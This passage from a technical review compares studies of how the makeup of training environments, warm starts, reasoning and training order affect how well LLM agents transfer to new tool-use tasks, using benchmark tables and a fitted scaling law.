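The kind of environment matters as well as the number. In DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025), reinforcement learning on artificial tool tasks alone clearly improved the supervised starting model on tau2-bench and MCPMark. An earlier release, whose reinforcement learning used only code and search environments, did no better on these tests than the supervised model. The two versions came from separate training runs, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but it suggests that training even a very large model on code and search doesn't automatically improve its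 use of other tools.

### Practice aimed at weaknesses

Developers can also choose new tasks based on where the agent fails. Dong and colleagues tested their agent on new tasks in a sample of environments. A second agent then read the failed attempts and listed the weakest environments and the likely causes of failure. The team generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses and continued the reinforcement learning.

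After two such rounds, the 14-billion-parameter agent improved from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL and from 29.5% to 38.1% on MCPMark's database tasks. An 8-billion-parameter agent from another project also improved, from 47.6% to 50.0% on BFCL and from 9.5% to 15.1% on the MCPMark tasks. For both agents, the second round helped less than the first. These gains are measured against the same agents before the extra rounds, so more training on randomly chosen tasks might have helped just as much. The MCPMark figures are also uncertain, because the database part seems to have only 21 tasks.

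### New tools or new tasks?

Szot and colleagues ran the experiment that the other studies lack, in which the total number of tasks stays fixed while its make-up changes. A language model wrote 64 apps, including stores, music players and messaging services, with a median of 144 functions each. The team could then control three quantities that determine the number of training tasks:

N = A × T × S

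A is the number of apps, T is the number of different requests per app, and S is the number of starting databases for each request. With S = 4, for example, the agent would get the request for a red mug in four versions of the store, each with its own products and customer records. A fourth setting, D, controls how much irrelevant data each database contains, such as old orders and similar products. Raising D makes tasks harder without changing the number of tasks.

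The team could have used reinforcement learning, because the environments had programs to check success. But it needed to train hundreds of models and judged that running reinforcement learning for every setting would be "prohibitively expensive". Instead, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the team kept the first attempt that passed the check. It then trained 849 models with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters to imitate different selections from these successes, covering 458,752 tasks in all. The results therefore show which examples are best to imitate and may not apply to learning from rewards.

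The team tested each model on AppWorld and on four new apps from its own generator. It scaled the results so that 0 is the untrained model's performance and 1 is the best performance by any trained model.

The best number of apps to train on grew with the budget of training tasks. Training on 8 apps gave the best results for budgets of 64 to 512 tasks, but 64 apps were clearly better from 4,096 tasks upward. Similarly, one database per request was best up to about 512 tasks, two from there to about 4,096, and four beyond that. More irrelevant data also helped most at large budgets.

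The likely explanation is that an agent needs a certain amount of practice in one app before it learns anything useful, after which more requests of the same kind add little. The agents had not simply run out of functions to learn in the smaller collections, since even with 1,024 requests per app, the tasks used only about half of a typical app's functions.

Szot and colleagues summarised these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the amount and make-up of the training data:

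score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of apps and data. The second is how close the agent gets to that ceiling, which depends on the number of requests per app. The team fitted the five constants separately for each model size.

With the constants for the 9-billion-parameter model, one database per request and a moderate amount of irrelevant data, the formula gives these scores:

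| Total tasks | 8 apps | 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 8,192 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Increasing the number of tasks 16-fold raises the score by 0.23 with 64 apps, but by only 0.06 with 8 apps, because the agent there is already near its ceiling.

The team tested the formula by fitting it without the quarter of the runs that used the most computing power, then predicting those runs' scores. The average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. However, the formula assumes that doubling the apps, the databases or the irrelevant data has the same effect, which the experiment doesn't establish. The constants also come from a single generator. In a smaller check with tasks from another generator, 32 apps gave worse results than 16 with fewer tasks but better results with 1,024, which agrees with the main result.

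The most practical test compares two training sets of 32,768 tasks each. The first has 32 apps, 1,024 requests per app and one database per request. The second has 64 apps, 128 requests per app, four databases per request and more irrelevant data. The table shows average success on AppWorld's harder test, BFCL multi-turn and ASTRA-Bench, a set of personal-assistant tasks. The last column shows results for models trained on the full collection for four passes.

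| Parameters | Untrained | More requests | More apps and databases | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 33.1% | 51.5% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| 9 billion | 45.8% | 58.2% | 60.5% | 69.1% |
| 27 billion | 65.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The varied recipe did better on every test at every model size, but its advantage shrank from 3.9 points for the smallest model to 1.4 for the largest. The recipes differ in four settings, so the comparison can't show which setting mattered. Using more data, by training on the full collection, added another 5 to 9 points, which was more than changing the recipe added.

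Neither recipe was always better than no training. On AppWorld's normal test, which the table leaves out, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% untrained and 47.0% with the better recipe. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 81.8% and 81.0%. Both models improved on this test only when trained on the full collection.

### Adding irrelevant text

The results on irrelevant data fit an earlier experiment with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues added text unrelated to the task to test their idea that information-rich environments do less harm to an agent's other abilities. In ALFWorld, for instance, the agent might read that a monitor was showing a shopping page, followed by a page from WebShop. The goal, the available actions and the reward stayed the same.

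Robotics researchers do something similar when they vary the lighting and textures in a simulator so that a robot doesn't come to depend on them. Too little extra text has no noticeable effect, and too much makes the task too hard to learn. The team suggests adding more until training success drops sharply. In the experiments, half of the attempts contained extra text.

The table shows average success in the held-out environments. These were Sokoban, ALFWorld and WebShop for both starting versions, plus SciWorld for the version trained on demonstrations. Each average excludes the environment used for training.

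| Starting version | Trained in | Before training | Ordinary training | With added text | Relative gain from added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop practice | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 22% |
| | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% | 30% |
| Demonstrations | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 7% |
| | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% | 33% |
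| | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% | 6% |

The paper reports larger relative gains for the first three rows (33%, 36% and 43%), but these don't match its scores, while the gains it reports for the other three rows do.

The added text raised the average score in all six cases, but every average stayed below its level before training. The typical loss in a held-out environment shrank from 9.5 points to 5.9 for the first starting version and from 5.1 to 2.8 for the second. Only one of the 15 individual scores ended above its starting level, which was the ALFWorld score of the version with demonstrations. It rose from 21.9% to 25.8% after training in WebShop. For two other scores, both in Sokoban, the added text turned a slight improvement into a slight loss.

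The method adds little overhead and had little effect on success in the training environments, where changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 4. The experiment is also better evidence than the team's ranking of four environments, because the researchers changed only one thing. It shows that extra text can protect existing abilities, but not that it helps an agent learn skills that carry over to new tasks.

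Developers can vary more than irrelevant text. For example, Lv and colleagues trained a supervised agent on varied demonstrations, which made it far better at handling changed tools and impossible tasks.

### What the warm start covers

Comparing the two starting versions also gives some evidence about warm starts. The version with demonstrations was warm-started on SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, but not Sokoban. The table shows how success changed, in points, after both versions received the same reinforcement learning.

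| Trained in | Tested in | Test environment in the warm start? | WebShop practice | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +1.5 | −4.3 |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +0.3 | −5.1 |

The version with demonstrations lost much less in the environments that its warm start covered. With the paper's alternative scores for the fourth row, the losses would be 23.6 and 20.5 points, so the protection would be small in that case. The warm start included failed examples from ALFWorld and WebShop, so the model may have benefited simply from seeing how these environments respond.

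Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm start makes abilities outside its coverage easier to lose. The evidence for this comes from one environment, Sokoban, where both versions started with success rates below 15%. The versions also differed in more than their demonstrations, since only one had begun with reinforcement learning in WebShop. A developer who knows which domains an agent will work in has good reason to include them in the warm start. If the developer doesn't know, a broad mixture seems safer than a narrow one, but this experiment didn't compare the two.

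### Reasoning before acting

Liu and colleagues also trained agents that chose each action without first writing out any reasoning. Success in the training environments rose in three of seven cases and fell in four.

In other environments, the agents without reasoning scored lower in 13 of the 17 comparisons for which the paper gives both figures. The largest drop came after training in ALFWorld, when success in WebShop was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. But the agents without reasoning did better in three of the five comparisons in Sokoban. The paper summarises some of the results as drops of more than 200%, which is impossible for a success rate. For the version with demonstrations, the individual scores imply average drops of 22% to 36% after training in WebShop, Sokoban or SciWorld.

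The team suggests that an agent without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. This is plausible, but the agents also had to do without reasoning during the tests, which may explain some of the drop. A model might do worse in WebShop without reasoning even before this training. Testing the starting models without reasoning would have shown how large this effect was.

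### One environment after another

A developer with several environments can train an agent in them one after another or mix them. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, by Xi and colleagues, tests every ordered pair of five environments by training a 7-billion-parameter agent in the first until it stops improving, then in the second.

Agents forgot little while training in a second environment, with scores in the first falling by an average of 2 points. WebShop, SearchQA and BabyAI scores barely changed in most cases. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

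Agents trained in two environments in sequence did better in the second than agents trained only there in just 5 of 20 cases, and they scored 2.3 points lower on average. The worst case was an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for an agent trained only there. These results are less favourable than the paper's conclusion that agents generally did as well in the second environment as if they had trained only there, or better.

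Adding a second training environment barely improved transfer. Agents trained in one environment gained an average of 3.4 points in the others, while agents trained in two gained an average of 3.8 points in the remaining three. This fits the results from Agent-World, where much of the improvement came between 10 and 500 environments. Two text games may be too few for agents to learn anything general.

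The order of training environments sometimes made a large difference. Training in WebShop and then ALFWorld raised the average in the other three environments by 7.5 points, while the reverse order lowered it by 4.9. Across the ten pairs, the two orders differed by about 5 points on average, more than the typical gain. Xi and colleagues suggest that going from easy to hard environments works better, noting that BabyAI followed by SearchQA beat the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10 in ALFWorld. But the same order was 10.7 points worse in WebShop. With one training run per order, chance could explain many of these differences.

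Ordering tasks within a single environment had a similarly modest effect. Training on easy tasks before hard ones beat a random mixture in 7 of 10 comparisons, but by an average of only 0.6 points.

The team also trained agents in all five environments in sequence. These agents performed about as well as one trained on a mixture of all five, though they forgot somewhat more in ALFWorld and SearchQA. This comparison covers only a few of the 120 possible orders. Mixing avoids having to choose an order, and Agent-World does this by including tasks from different environments in each training batch.

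### Why forgetting can be mild

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and attributed this to the model learning from text it generated itself. The penalty for drifting from the original model and the method of calculating advantages were not the main reasons.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters whether the training text comes from demonstrations or from the model's own attempts. A language model gives each possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a demonstration contains a token to which the model gives probability p, supervised fine-tuning raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model instead learns from its own attempts and earns a reward of 1 only when it writes that token, which happens a fraction p of the time, the average increase is proportional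 to p × (1 − p). For a token with a probability of 1%, these values are 0.99 for a demonstration and about 0.01 for the model's own attempts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises the second value to about 0.1, still far smaller than the first. Demonstrations can therefore change a model a lot, while training on its own attempts mostly strengthens what it already tends to do.

This doesn't prevent forgetting altogether. Liu and colleagues trained a model briefly in WebShop, and it lost more than half of its success there when it was then trained elsewhere. Xi and colleagues trained their agents in WebShop until performance stopped improving, and those agents lost at most 1.4 points. Skills may be easier to keep once they are well established, but the two studies also used different models, and no one has tested this explanation directly.

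### Several harnesses

None of these choices addresses the agent's dependence on its harness. Szot and colleagues tested their models with unfamiliar tools, but kept the training prompt and the same way of calling tools in every benchmark. The agent listed the available apps, looked up a function's documentation and wrote Python code to call it. Their gains therefore show transfer to new tools and tasks within a familiar harness.

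In *OpenForgeRL*, most of the gain from training in one harness did not carry over to two others, which is a reason to train in several. An agent trained that way can't rely on one tool-call format or one way of shortening the record, because only the task and the final check stay the same. But the experiment used only one harness for training, so it didn't test whether using several helps. A fair test would train one agent in a single harness and another in several, with the same number of attempts, and then evaluate both in a harness neither had seen.

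### The choices compared

The confidence ratings in this table concern transfer to new tasks, not performance in the training environments.

| Choice | Evidence | Size of effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many varied environments | Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who may not have held the number of tasks fixed | 2.5 to 5 points from 100 to 422 environments; 20 points from none to 1,978, including the effect of training itself | Moderate |
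| More apps and databases instead of more requests, with a large budget | Szot and colleagues, with a fixed number of tasks but only imitation | 1.4 to 3.9 points, smallest for the largest model | High for imitation, low for reinforcement learning |
| Irrelevant text in observations | Liu and colleagues, with support from Szot and colleagues' imitation results | Losses elsewhere shrank by about 40% | Moderate |
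| A warm start that covers the domains where the agent will work | Liu and colleagues, two starting versions | Smaller losses in all four comparisons, by 3 to 15 points | Moderate |
| A narrow warm start when those domains are unknown | Liu and colleagues, one uncovered environment | Changes about 5 to 6 points worse | Low |
| Reasoning before each action | Liu and colleagues, who removed it in both training and testing | Better in 13 of 17 comparisons | Moderate |
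| A second environment after the first | Xi and colleagues, 20 ordered pairs | Average gain elsewhere of 3.8 points instead of 3.4; about 2 points forgotten | Low for better transfer, moderate for mild forgetting |
| Renamed tools, failures and impossible tasks | Lv and colleagues, imitation only | Refusals of impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6% | High for imitation, low for reinforcement learning |
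| Several harnesses | Indirect, from agents trained in one harness | Unknown | Low |
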